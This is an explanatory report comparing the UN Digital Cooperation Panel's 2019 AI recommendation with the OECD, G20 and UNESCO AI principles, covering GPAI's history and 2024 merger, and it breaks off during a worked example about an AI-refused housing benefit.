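# The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation and the OECD, G20 and UNESCO frameworks on AI

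## The UN Panel and its recommendation on AI, 2018 to June 2019

Between May 2019 and November 2021, governments agreed on principles for artificial intelligence (AI) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Group of Twenty (G20) and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO). In June 2019, the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a group of advisers to the UN Secretary-General, also published a recommendation on AI in its report *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. The report examined why international bodies so often duplicate each other's digital work and proposed three ways to coordinate it.

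### Four institutions and the texts they issue

The United Nations Secretariat is the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who took office in 2017. It can commission studies and convene meetings, but it cannot make rules for the UN's 193 member states. A report from a panel that the Secretary-General appoints is therefore advice, which states may take up or ignore.

The OECD dates from 1961 and is much smaller, with 36 members in mid-2019, most of them wealthy market economies. It drew up four criteria for admitting new members, one of which was "like-mindedness", according to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia. The OECD's text on AI is a Recommendation. Unlike OECD Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, Recommendations have no legal force, but they carry a political commitment, and governments are expected to do their best to carry them out.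 Non-members can also sign up to a Recommendation, and the OECD calls every government that does so an adherent.

The G20 is a forum of large economies. In 2019 it comprised 19 countries and the European Union; the African Union joined in 2023. Its members include China, India, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which do not belong to the OECD. G20 members account for 85 percent of world output, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*. The group has no headquarters or staff, and it decides by consensus under a presidency that rotates every year. The G20 (2025), in a review of its own work, defined its informality as having no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Its resolutions declare political intent but have no legal force, according to DW's *G20* (2018). Attendance at the summit also depends on the host. The United States did not invite South Africa,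 a founding member, to the December 2026 meeting in Miami, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

UNESCO is a UN agency that almost every state belongs to, but the United States left at the end of 2018 and was not a member when the agency wrote and adopted its AI text. UNESCO works through conventions, recommendations and declarations. Conventions bind the states that ratify them. States are politically and morally obliged to implement recommendations, although these are not binding, according to *UNESCO instruments*, Right to Education's guide to the agency's texts on schooling. Declarations set out principles "intended to inspire the action of Member States", according to a catalogue entry from the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

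Lawyers use the term "soft law" for norms that states or companies agree to follow but that no court can enforce as law. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation used it mainly for norms, guidelines and codes of conduct among businesses and technologists. One example it gave was the code on illegal hate speech that the European Commission agreed with large internet companies in 2016. The Panel also distinguished multilateral cooperation, which takes place among governments, from multi-stakeholder cooperation, which also includes companies, civil society, academics and technical bodies.

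### The Panel's membership and mandate

Guterres announced the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the Panel) on 12 July 2018. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) reported his view that existing international cooperation was "unequal to the challenge" of digital change. Melinda Gates, of the Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, co-chaired the Panel. The other 18 members included ministers from Botswana, Norway, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, Google's Vinton Cerf, the economist Jean Tirole and Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation. All served in a personal capacity, so a minister's agreement did not commit their government. Donors, including eight governments, funded a small secretariat in New York and Geneva.

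The Panel had nine months to produce its report. Its terms of reference, which did not mention AI, asked for an independent contribution to public debate, covering good practices, gaps and challenges in digital cooperation, with recommendations for more effective systems. They also stated that the Panel "shall avoid duplication with existing forums for digital cooperation" and required it to respect current UN structures and the prerogatives of states, industry and the technical community. This made the brief awkward, because the Panel had to find out where cooperation was failing without intruding on the roles of those already involved.

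Panel members and staff were in contact with more than 4,000 people from 104 states and several hundred organisations, according to the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*. The Panel looked more closely at about 1,200 core participants and found that 40% were women, 3% were under 30, 20% came from North America and 8% came from Latin America and the Caribbean. The Panel conceded that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices". It handed over its report on 10 June 2019, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019).

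### Recommendation 3C

Most of the report concerns subjects other than AI, such as internet access, mobile money and cybersecurity. The Panel's recommendation on AI, numbered 3C, is four sentences long and appears under the heading of human rights and human agency.

In the opening sentence, the Panel called for people to be able to explain the decisions of "autonomous intelligent systems" and for humans to remain accountable for their use. It gave its reasons in the report's third chapter, writing that many algorithms reflect their creators' biases and that gaps in the training data can automate existing patterns of discrimination. Often nobody notices, even when a system helps decide who gets a home loan or public health care, and the harm can be complicated to correct.

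Courts assume they can trace a decision to a person, but when a machine acts autonomously, the people who designed, trained, adapted or deployed it may be able to evade responsibility for what it does. The Panel did not settle who should be liable. It wrote that, depending on the case, liability might rest with the developers, whoever chose the training data, whoever deployed the system, or some combination of them.

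Recommendation 3C then calls for audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, which both governments and other stakeholders should help develop. This is the most practical clause in 3C but also the least detailed. The Panel named no auditor, existing standard or deadline, though it was more specific in other recommendations. Recommendation 1A sets a target of 2030 for affordable digital access, and 3A makes the Secretary-General responsible for organising a review of human rights law. The rest of the report mentions audits only briefly, for instance in a list of ideas for building trust in technology companies.

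The third sentence is the bluntest: "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." In the third chapter, it follows a passage on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select targets and kill without a human operator. Guterres wanted a ban on such weapons, and the Panel supported him. But 3C does not contain the words "weapon" or "ban". Read literally, it is broader than Guterres's position, since it could cover a hospital system that rations intensive care, but also weaker, since it includes no call for states to prohibit anything. The Panel did not say which decisions it counted as matters of life and death.

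Recommendation 3C ends by calling for more cooperation to "think through" how these standards should apply in different social settings, together with principles such as transparency and non-bias. Bias, which opens the Panel's discussion of the problem, appears in the recommendation only as a subject for further thought. In the third chapter, the Panel wanted AI used "with extreme caution" in decisions about people's rights or their social and economic opportunities, and wanted individuals to have a meaningful chance to appeal, but 3C includes neither point. The United Nations launch announcement reduced 3C further, to explainable decisions and human accountability.

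It is unknown how much support 3C had within the Panel. The Panel endorsed the report as a whole, but the members introduced their recommendations by "noting that not all Panel members were supportive of all recommendations". They published no votes or dissenting statements. The only disagreement they described in any detail was about digital identity systems, which could help people without legal papers but are open to abuse.

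### A thousand mechanisms and six gaps

The Panel thought the world already had plenty of digital cooperation. A UN study in 2015 had counted 680 separate mechanisms, and by May 2019 the number had passed a thousand. Many of the technical ones worked well. The trouble lay with the social, economic and ethical questions, where the Panel found six gaps:

- Digital issues ranked low on many political agendas. Forums such as the G20 had only recently begun to take them up regularly.
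- Technical and standard-setting bodies often left out small and developing countries, women, indigenous communities and others, or invited them without making sure they could take part effectively.
- The mechanisms overlapped so much that the whole had become complex without necessarily being effective, and it had "no simple entry point".
- Digital questions cut across institutions that each make policy on their own. One body may treat data as a matter of technical standards, another as trade and a third as human rights.
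- Reliable data were scarce. Estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime ran from $600 billion to $6 trillion.
- Governments, companies and civil society did not trust each other enough.

The fifth gap affected the Panel's own report. As a further example, the Panel gave estimates of the AI market in 2025 from $60 billion to $17 trillion, but the title of the study it cited for the higher figure gives $169.4 billion.

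For AI principles, the third and fourth gaps matter most. The Panel thought the third, overlap, was hardest on those with small budgets, such as developing countries and small firms, which cannot follow the same debate in several forums at once. It illustrated the fourth with the EU's data protection law, which required the details of people who register domain names to stay private. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates those names, was unprepared to change its policy of publishing the details. The Panel thought a mechanism linking data protection and domain name policy could have helped ICANN prepare.

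The Panel acknowledged that digital issues often do not fit the traditional mandates of UN agencies, and that some agencies had tried to expand their mandates, "causing overlaps and friction". Agencies duplicated each other's work, often without sharing information, and outsiders struggled to tell their many forums and initiatives apart. More than one agency was already working on AI. The Panel's survey of UN activity listed an AI summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, under convening, and a UNESCO initiative on AI and human values under debating norms.

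### Three models for coordination

The members could not agree on a remedy. Some thought it best to strengthen existing agencies. The Panel offered three models as starting points for a consultation that it asked the Secretary-General to organise. The design of each model implies a way of handling rival AI principles written by several bodies, though the Panel did not work through that case.

Internet Governance Forum Plus would build on the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN-convened meeting that emerged from a world summit in Tunis in 2005. Anyone can take part in the forum, and critics complained that it produced few results anyone could act on. The Panel wanted to add, among other things, a Cooperation Accelerator to look for points of agreement between institutions and a Policy Incubator to work on possible gaps in regulation. When asked about a gap, the Incubator would first check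 whether existing norms could fill it, and would assemble a group to propose new ones only if they could not. For AI, that would mean comparing existing sets of principles before anyone drafted another. The forum could not make binding decisions, however, so a body that wanted its own text could still write one.

Distributed co-governance is modelled on the networks that run the internet's technical standards. Any group of interested parties could form a network on an issue and design voluntary norms, which governments could then choose to make law. A "network of networks" would loosely coordinate these groups, with an annual forum and a "norm exchange" to connect the communities involved. This model allows more overlap than the others. For example, three networks could produce three sets of AI principles that compete for adopters. The Panel wanted the results to be coherent but gave the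 "network of networks" no power to ensure this.

The third model, the digital commons architecture, draws on the way states treat the sea and outer space as shared domains. Work would be divided into tracks, each led by an organisation such as a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multi-stakeholder forum. The tracks would report to an annual meeting, serviced by a small secretariat inside the UN. Of the three models, this one deals most directly with duplication, since the Panel expected the meeting to help by "clarifying who is doing what, eliminating potential overlap". AI principles would presumably have a track and a lead organisation. The Panel's suggestions for early work included a global process for certifying the ethics of new technology. The model has no procedure for choosing between two organisations that both want to lead.

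All three models give the UN a light role in convening and coordinating, and none gives it authority over bodies outside the UN. The first model got the most immediate attention, because the Internet Governance Forum ran its own consultation on it before meeting in Berlin in November 2019. Seven national governments, Microsoft and the Internet Society were among those that responded. The organisers asked respondents how to answer concerns that the plan went beyond the forum's mandate, and noted that donations to its voluntary trust fund had historically been too small to cover even its basic budget. The forum later gained a ten-member leadership panel, on the advice of the Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*.

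### The AI initiatives in the report, and one absence

The Panel cited much other work on AI. It listed the International Panel on AI among recent initiatives that showed a need for stronger cooperation. Canada and France had announced that body in December 2018, and it later became the Global Partnership on AI. The UN Panel cited UNESCO twice, for the human values initiative and for a study of how AI affects rights such as privacy and free expression. On bias, it pointed to the ethics initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. A note on the sources for its values also lists the Asilomar Principles of 2017, the Montreal Declaration of 2018 and the guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019.

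The Panel's report does not mention the OECD AI Principles in its main text, six annexes or 214 notes, although the OECD had adopted them on 22 May 2019, 19 days before the Panel submitted the report. The report refers to the OECD repeatedly in connection with taxation, consumer protection, privacy and the measurement of digital inclusion, and the Panel thanked it as a partner in the consultations. The report does not explain the omission. One note counts national internet forums as of 31 May, which suggests that the report was still being edited nine days after the OECD adopted the principles.

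The gap is most visible in the Panel's argument for Recommendation 3C. The Panel wrote that it supported an "emerging global consensus" in favour of explainable decisions and human accountability. It cited no document as evidence of that consensus, even though the OECD's members had just adopted principles that contained both ideas.

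## The OECD and G20 principles and the Global Partnership on AI, from 2019

The OECD took about a year to produce its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the Panel could have cited for its "emerging global consensus". In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form a group of experts to work out what principles for AI might contain. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and technical bodies. According to the Recommendation's background notes, they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai.

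The committee wrote a draft from the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers, meeting as the OECD Council, adopted it on 22 May. Governments therefore settled the wording of ideas that outsiders had helped to shape. All 36 members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to the OECD's announcement.

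### Five principles and five recommendations

The text opens with five principles, mostly for "AI actors". The OECD defined these as those who play an active role in the life of an AI system, including people and organisations that only deploy or operate one. The principles are:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone with a stake in AI should aim for outcomes that benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting the natural environment.
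- Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should uphold democratic values, the rule of law and people's rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. They should have safeguards, such as the capacity for a human to decide.
- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to understand its outcome. Those it affects badly should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.
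- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without unreasonable safety risks. AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks throughout a system's life.
- Accountability. AI actors should answer for whether their systems work properly and respect the other principles, according to their roles.

The Panel discussed the chance to challenge an outcome but left it out of Recommendation 3C. The OECD's wording is cautious, however, because all the principles except the one on growth and well-being have requirements that depend on the context and the "state of art". A company that cannot explain its model's output could reply that nobody yet knows how to. That concession was realistic in 2019, but it makes breaches of the principles hard to identify.

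The OECD's five recommendations to governments lean towards helping AI develop, and none is to prohibit any use of it. Governments should consider long-term public investment in research and in open datasets that respect privacy. They should foster a "digital ecosystem", meaning the infrastructure developers need and ways to share data and knowledge. They should consider letting developers test systems in controlled settings, and adapt regulation to encourage innovation and competition. The OECD also asked governments to train people, support workers whom AI displaces, and cooperate on technical standards and comparable measurements.

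### From the OECD to the G20

The text reached the G20 within three weeks, under Japan's presidency. Trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached the "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. All G20 members took part, according to the G20 (2019) statement. The Panel delivered its report on 10 June, one day after the ministers issued a document with far wider government backing.

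The G20 (2019) annex reproduces all ten OECD items almost word for word but omits the OECD's preamble, definitions and instructions for follow-up. The G20 version therefore repeatedly uses the term "AI actors" without defining it, and it assigns no one to check what G20 members do.

The main substantive change is in the opening sentence of the G20 text. The OECD recommended that adherents implement both the principles and the recommendations to governments. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without approving them. The ministers described the recommendations as guidance for policy makers to consider.

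At the Osaka summit on 28 and 29 June, the leaders committed to "a human-centered approach to AI" and said that they "welcome" the principles, which they called non-binding. The leaders of the G20 (2019) used a stronger verb, "endorse", in the same declaration for principles on infrastructure investment and on protecting whistleblowers. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto includes the human-centred approach in its list of the Osaka commitments, but puts the words about welcoming the principles in square brackets. The leaders made a general political commitment, with no deadline, report or specific measure attached.

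The OECD has read more into it. Its Secretary-General, Ángel Gurría, told the leaders that they were affirming AI that "respects ethical and democratic values, is transparent, safe and accountable", according to the OECD account of the summit. The OECD has since written that the leaders "endorsed" the principles. The international trade union movement wrote the same in the ITUC assessment of Osaka, but noted that the declaration does not go into what the principles contain.

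The G20's welcome, though weak, brought in governments that the OECD had not reached. China, India and Russia were not among the adherents that the OECD listed at the end of 2023, but in Tsukuba all three supported a text that asks AI actors to respect human rights, the rule of law and "democratic values". Beijing and Moscow may not understand those words as OECD members do, and without definitions or reporting they never have to explain their interpretation. Other governments can still quote the language back to them, and it is now harder to dismiss the principles as purely Western.

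### How the OECD follows up its principles

The OECD took on the monitoring duties that the G20 left out. In February 2020 it launched a network of outside experts called ONE AI and the AI Policy Observatory, a website with a database of national policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in each participating country to report new policies through a structured survey. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's (2024) implementation report for its ministers. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 adherents had one by the time of the report.

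The OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation, but its evidence is fairly weak. Governments report on themselves, and a count of initiatives cannot show whether AI systems became fairer or safer. It also cannot show that the principles caused governments to write their strategies, since many would probably have written them anyway.

The OECD's influence on law shows most clearly in its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It fit chatbots and image generators poorly, because they produce content and may have objectives that nobody spelled out. In November 2023 the OECD Council revised the definition so that objectives can be implicit, outputs include content, and systems may keep adapting after deployment. According to the OECD, the EU's AI Act,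 which is binding law, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the new version. The OECD also lists the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definition.

A shared definition helps companies because they can expect different laws to cover roughly the same systems, even if the laws require different things. The OECD's examples of countries using the principles themselves are looser. It reported that cross-sector principles in Israel and the United Kingdom reflect the OECD principles, and that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the OECD principles in national strategies and governance frameworks.

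In May 2024 the Council revised the principles too. The OECD now asks for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It added passages on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and asked governments to make their rules for AI work together across borders. It moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, which had been a single sentence.

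AI actors should now give people plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, which is more specific than the 2019 wording on understanding an outcome. But they need to do so only "where feasible and useful", a condition the earlier text did not contain. The revision did not change the G20 annex, so the two versions, almost identical in 2019, now differ. The OECD must next report on implementation by 2029 and then at least every ten years, which is a long interval for this technology.

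### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France had meanwhile been trying to set up the International Panel on AI, which they had announced in December 2018. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of leading Western economies, would establish it. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) reported that the two countries modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Its stated mission also included promoting AI, however. SSTI's *Global panel planned to study changes wrought by AI* reported that the panel would "support and guide the responsible adoption" of the technology.

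The United States objected because the White House thought the body would be unnecessary bureaucracy and could hinder AI development, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts*. The other six G7 members agreed to go ahead, and the EU, India and New Zealand were interested. France's digital affairs minister, Cédric O, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the G7 had rejected the proposal in 2019 and that negotiations then moved to the OECD. In October 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced that the OECD would host the secretariat of the body, by then called the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

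The United States decided to join the Global Partnership on AI in May 2020 after first refusing, apparently because staying out would have let China gain influence in the group, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). Global Government Forum dated the launch to 28 May, when technology ministers met online, but the members issued their founding statement on 15 June. The 15 founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

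GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) named four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts would also look at how AI could help with COVID-19. GPAI had a secretariat in Paris and two centres of expertise to support its projects. The centre in Montréal covered responsible AI and data governance, and the one in Paris covered the other two subjects. A third centre, in Tokyo, joined later.

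The founders wanted GPAI and the OECD to do different jobs. Their statement contrasted GPAI's "scientific and technical work" with the OECD's "policy leadership". GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) separated these roles more firmly. The partnership would work on applying AI and implementing the OECD's principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". It would stay out of national defence, and each of its publications had to state that GPAI was separate from the OECD.

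The terms also kept part of the original plan by giving GPAI the task of assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", which closely follows the climate panel's mandate. But assessing the evidence on AI for governments is hard to separate from policy work, and the OECD was already doing much of it.

### The merger of 2024

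The agreement that placed GPAI's secretariat at the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed, as GPAI (2024) explained in its merger proposal. Members extended the agreement by six months while a working group considered the options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's executive council chose the joint body in March 2024, and the partners announced it in New Delhi in July.

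The proposal was meant to cut costs and duplication. GPAI's terms of reference had listed "reducing duplication" among its aims, but its work overlapped with ONE AI's. GPAI had a group on data governance while ONE AI had one on data and privacy, and GPAI's work on responsible AI was close to ONE AI's work on risk and accountability. The merger combined the experts into one community with one secretariat. Members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget would contribute €20,000 a year, down from €54,000.

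The intended split held for the principles, which GPAI copied from the OECD into an annex to its terms instead of writing its own. For policy analysis, the split ended with the merger. GPAI's plenary, its main working body, now approves analysis, guidance documents and policy frameworks. At a ministerial meeting in February 2026, GPAI (2026) listed projects that included tracking national policies, studying AI agents and writing a policy toolkit with countries and organisations outside the partnership. It also planned to expand the system through which companies report on the voluntary code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative.

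Applied work continues mainly at the centres in Paris, Montréal and Tokyo, which run pilot projects. They can also pursue projects outside the agreed programme, but must fund them from other sources and publish the results under a separate brand. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Montréal centre, still describes GPAI in the old terms, as supporting "cutting-edge research and applied activities", although the report is largely about regulation and standards.

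The merger also reduced the formal power of outside experts. They had held half of the 12 seats on GPAI's steering committee, which decided by a two-thirds majority. Its successor only prepares proposals for the plenary. There, governments decide by consensus, and experts, companies, unions and civil society can speak but not vote.

### A club of rich countries?

Most OECD members are rich countries, which is an obvious objection to treating the organisation as a source of global principles. The OECD's main reply, in *Evolving with innovation*, a post on its AI website about the 2024 revision, is that the principles are not binding, so each government can adapt them to its own circumstances and introduce them at a pace it can manage. The OECD adds that both major economies and developing countries have adopted them.

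Membership only partly supports this. The post counts 47 adherents in 2024, including the EU. The number is probably higher now, because Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026 and new GPAI members have to adhere to the OECD text. But only Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine joined the original 42 between May 2019 and the end of 2023. By then, no country in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa had adhered.

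GPAI has a somewhat wider membership. It had 29 members before the merger, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, and now has 46 countries plus the EU. India, Senegal and Serbia belonged without being on the OECD's 2023 list of adherents, because GPAI used to accept countries that endorsed its own annexed copy of the principles. The OECD no longer offers applicants that choice, according to its *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The G20 countries outside GPAI are China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa.

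All GPAI members now take part on an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD, and their citizens are to be eligible for jobs in GPAI's secretariat. This is a concession, but it applies only within the partnership. GPAI follows OECD rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD's. The OECD Council, on which only OECD members vote, still controls the text of the Recommendation. India was chairing GPAI when the Council revised the principles in May 2024, but had no vote because it is not an OECD member.

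## UNESCO's Recommendation and how the four texts compare, 2019 to 2021 and after

Almost every government had a vote on UNESCO's text, unlike the OECD's. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, in which all member states sit, decided that it was "timely and relevant" to prepare an international standard on the ethics of AI, according to the *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The OECD had adopted its principles six months earlier. Member states asked for a recommendation rather than a convention, so a binding treaty was never considered. Japan, which had secured G20 agreement on AI principles that summer, helped pay for the work, according to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics*.

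### From expert draft to adoption

UNESCO's Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group in March 2020. The group had to work online because of the pandemic, and it finished a first version of the Recommendation in about six weeks, according to UNESCO's *Outcome Document* (2020). UNESCO consulted outsiders in June and July. The experts revised their text by early September, and UNESCO sent it to governments for written comments.

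Governments then took over the drafting. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021) records that UNESCO circulated a new version in March 2021. Technical and legal experts chosen by the member states negotiated it in two online sessions, in the last week of April and from 21 to 25 June. The General Conference adopted the result on 23 November 2021. The OECD's process had also moved from experts to governments, but at UNESCO 193 states could ask for changes.

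### What changed between the drafts

The list of predecessors was among the passages later cut. In May 2020 the experts named the Panel's report, the OECD Recommendation and the G20 AI Principles in their preamble. In September they added the Roadmap, which Guterres had published in June. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also listed the Panel among UNESCO's future partners, although the Panel had finished its work more than a year earlier.

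By 25 June 2021 all four names had gone from the preamble. In their place, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a single clause about the "many existing national policies, other frameworks and initiatives" of UN entities, other intergovernmental organisations, companies and researchers. Nearly all the documents it still names are ones that states had adopted in the UN or UNESCO, such as treaties and General Assembly resolutions. It no longer names reports by experts and UN officials, or texts from groups with fewer members. The negotiators seem to have cared more about who had approved a document than about its contents. The adopted version mentions the Panel once, in a paragraph about sharing data, and never mentions the Roadmap, the OECD or the G20.

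Several other changes weakened the text. The final version dropped the September 2020 draft's calls for states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI and for UNESCO to help publish an index comparing countries' policies. It also removed sexual orientation and gender identity from the lists of grounds on which AI should not exclude people, which now end with "any other grounds". The draft called on public authorities to open their ethical impact assessments to the public, and the final version added "where appropriate". It limited the scope to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate".

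States also inserted "on a voluntary basis" into the sentence that recommends the text to them. Many stressed during the talks that the instrument was entirely voluntary, according to *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), a comment by the civil society group Global Partners Digital. The group still expected the text to carry significant weight as a norm.

The text also became stronger in places. The adopted version adds language on social scoring and mass surveillance, protection for whistle-blowers and a right to have an official review a decision, all of which were missing from the September draft. It also tells public bodies to prohibit a system that would breach human rights standards, whereas the draft told them only to check whether it would. Some of these changes may date from UNESCO's own revision in the winter of 2020 to 2021, before the negotiators met, but governments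 accepted them.

### Values, principles and policy areas

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the published edition of the adopted text, has 141 numbered paragraphs, compared with the four sentences of Recommendation 3C. It starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

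Ten principles make the values more concrete. Several overlap with the OECD's, such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. Others, including proportionality, public awareness and human oversight, have no separate OECD counterpart. Proportionality means that a government or company should justify both its decision to use AI and its choice of method.

UNESCO also declined to give a single definition of AI, arguing that any definition would have to change with the technology. The OECD's 2023 rewrite of its own definition supports this argument, although a vague description like UNESCO's is harder to copy into a law.

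The eleven policy areas take up most of the document. They are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, economy and labour, and health and social well-being. Nearly every paragraph in them begins with "Member States should". The provisions that go furthest beyond the OECD text are these:

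- **Ethical impact assessment.** Governments should set out a procedure, above all for public authorities, to predict what an AI system will do to human rights, workers, the environment and vulnerable people. The procedure should include review by outsiders. Developers should test a system that might endanger human rights broadly before they put it on the market.
- **Social scoring and mass surveillance.** AI systems "should not be used" for either purpose. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* called this an explicit ban, which overstates it. The sentence is part of a voluntary text, and UNESCO did not define either term. A government could accept it and maintain that its own cameras and databases are something else.
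- **Environment.** States and companies should assess the carbon footprint, energy use and raw materials of AI systems and reduce the damage. Where the harm to the environment is disproportionate, "AI should not be used".
- **Gender.** States should reserve money in their public budgets for gender-responsive schemes and include a gender action plan in national digital policies.
- **Culture.** States should examine how translation software and voice assistants affect endangered languages and dialects, and press technology companies to make local works easier to find.

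The Recommendation also gives more attention to poorer countries. It assigns the most technologically advanced states a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced, and says companies from countries with ethical standards should follow those standards when they export AI to countries that have none. It specifies no funding amounts for any of this.

### The four texts side by side

The OECD column below describes the 2019 text and marks what the 2024 revision changed. The G20 column mostly refers to the OECD column. The G20 text has no follow-up of its own, but the OECD's *Examples of AI* (2020) listed some of the steps that G20 and guest countries had taken.

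| | Recommendation 3C (2019) | OECD AI Principles (2019) | G20 AI Principles (2019) | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People can explain a system's decisions | People can understand an outcome and challenge it, using plain information on factors and logic. **2024:** plain information also on data and processes, but only "where feasible and useful" | As OECD 2019 | Reasons for decisions that affect rights; a meaningful explanation unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or low risk |
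| Accountability | Humans are accountable for use | AI actors answer for systems according to their roles. **2024:** traceability and risk management moved here and expanded | As OECD 2019, but "AI actors" undefined | Responsibility always lies with people or legal entities; no legal personality for AI |
| Audit or certification | Both, against engineering and ethical standards | Neither, only traceability | As OECD 2019 | Systems open to audit; states encouraged to consider certification |
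| Life and death decisions | Not to be delegated to machines | Not mentioned; general "capacity for human determination". **2024:** "human agency and oversight", and ways to override or retire a system | As OECD 2019 | A human makes the final decision; "as a rule" no ceding to AI |
| Human rights | In the heading only | AI actors respect them. **2024:** adds action on misinformation that respects free expression | As OECD 2019 | States prohibit public uses that would violate their obligations |
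| Environment | Not mentioned | One example of a beneficial outcome. **2024:** names environmental sustainability | As OECD 2019 | A value and a policy area of its own |
| Help for developing countries | Not mentioned | They are to cooperate with others; no aid specified | As OECD 2019; ministers add "special attention" to their inclusion | Funding, expertise, data and infrastructure, with no amounts |
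| Who agreed to it | Panel of 20 in a personal capacity, not all backing every recommendation | 36 members and 6 other states. **2024:** 47 adherents, including the EU | 19 countries and the EU | 193 member states, without the United States |
| Follow-up | None specified | Report to the Council after five years, then regularly. **2024:** next by 2029, then at least every ten years | None specified | States monitor themselves; UNESCO supplies methods |

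The Panel and UNESCO both covered certification and life-and-death decisions, which the OECD and G20 left out. UNESCO's statement that such decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems" is very close to the Panel's. UNESCO's experts knew the Panel's report, so they may have borrowed the idea, but the adopted text does not credit the Panel for it.

The table also shows that UNESCO's text has the most detailed provisions, even though it had to satisfy by far the most governments. One explanation is that nobody can enforce the Recommendation, so members could add each other's priorities, such as gender or endangered languages, without having to fund them or change their laws.

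### A refused benefit

Suppose a welfare agency buys an AI system that decides who receives a housing benefit. The system turns down an applicant, who wants to know why and to have someone review the case.

Under Recommendation 3C, the developer should have built the system so that someone can explain its decision, and a human should be accountable for its use. An audit might have caught a faulty system earlier. But the Panel did not say whether the agency or the developer should give the explanation, and 3C does not cover appeals. Neither faces consequences for ignoring the recommendation, because no government had signed it.

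The OECD AI Principles give the applicant more. Both the agency and the developer are AI actors, because the agency operates the system and the developer built it. The agency should tell the applicant that it used AI and explain plainly the factors and logic behind the refusal, so that the applicant can challenge it. The developer should keep data and design decisions traceable so that the agency has this information to pass on. Both can cite the "state of art" as a reason for doing less if the model is too opaque.

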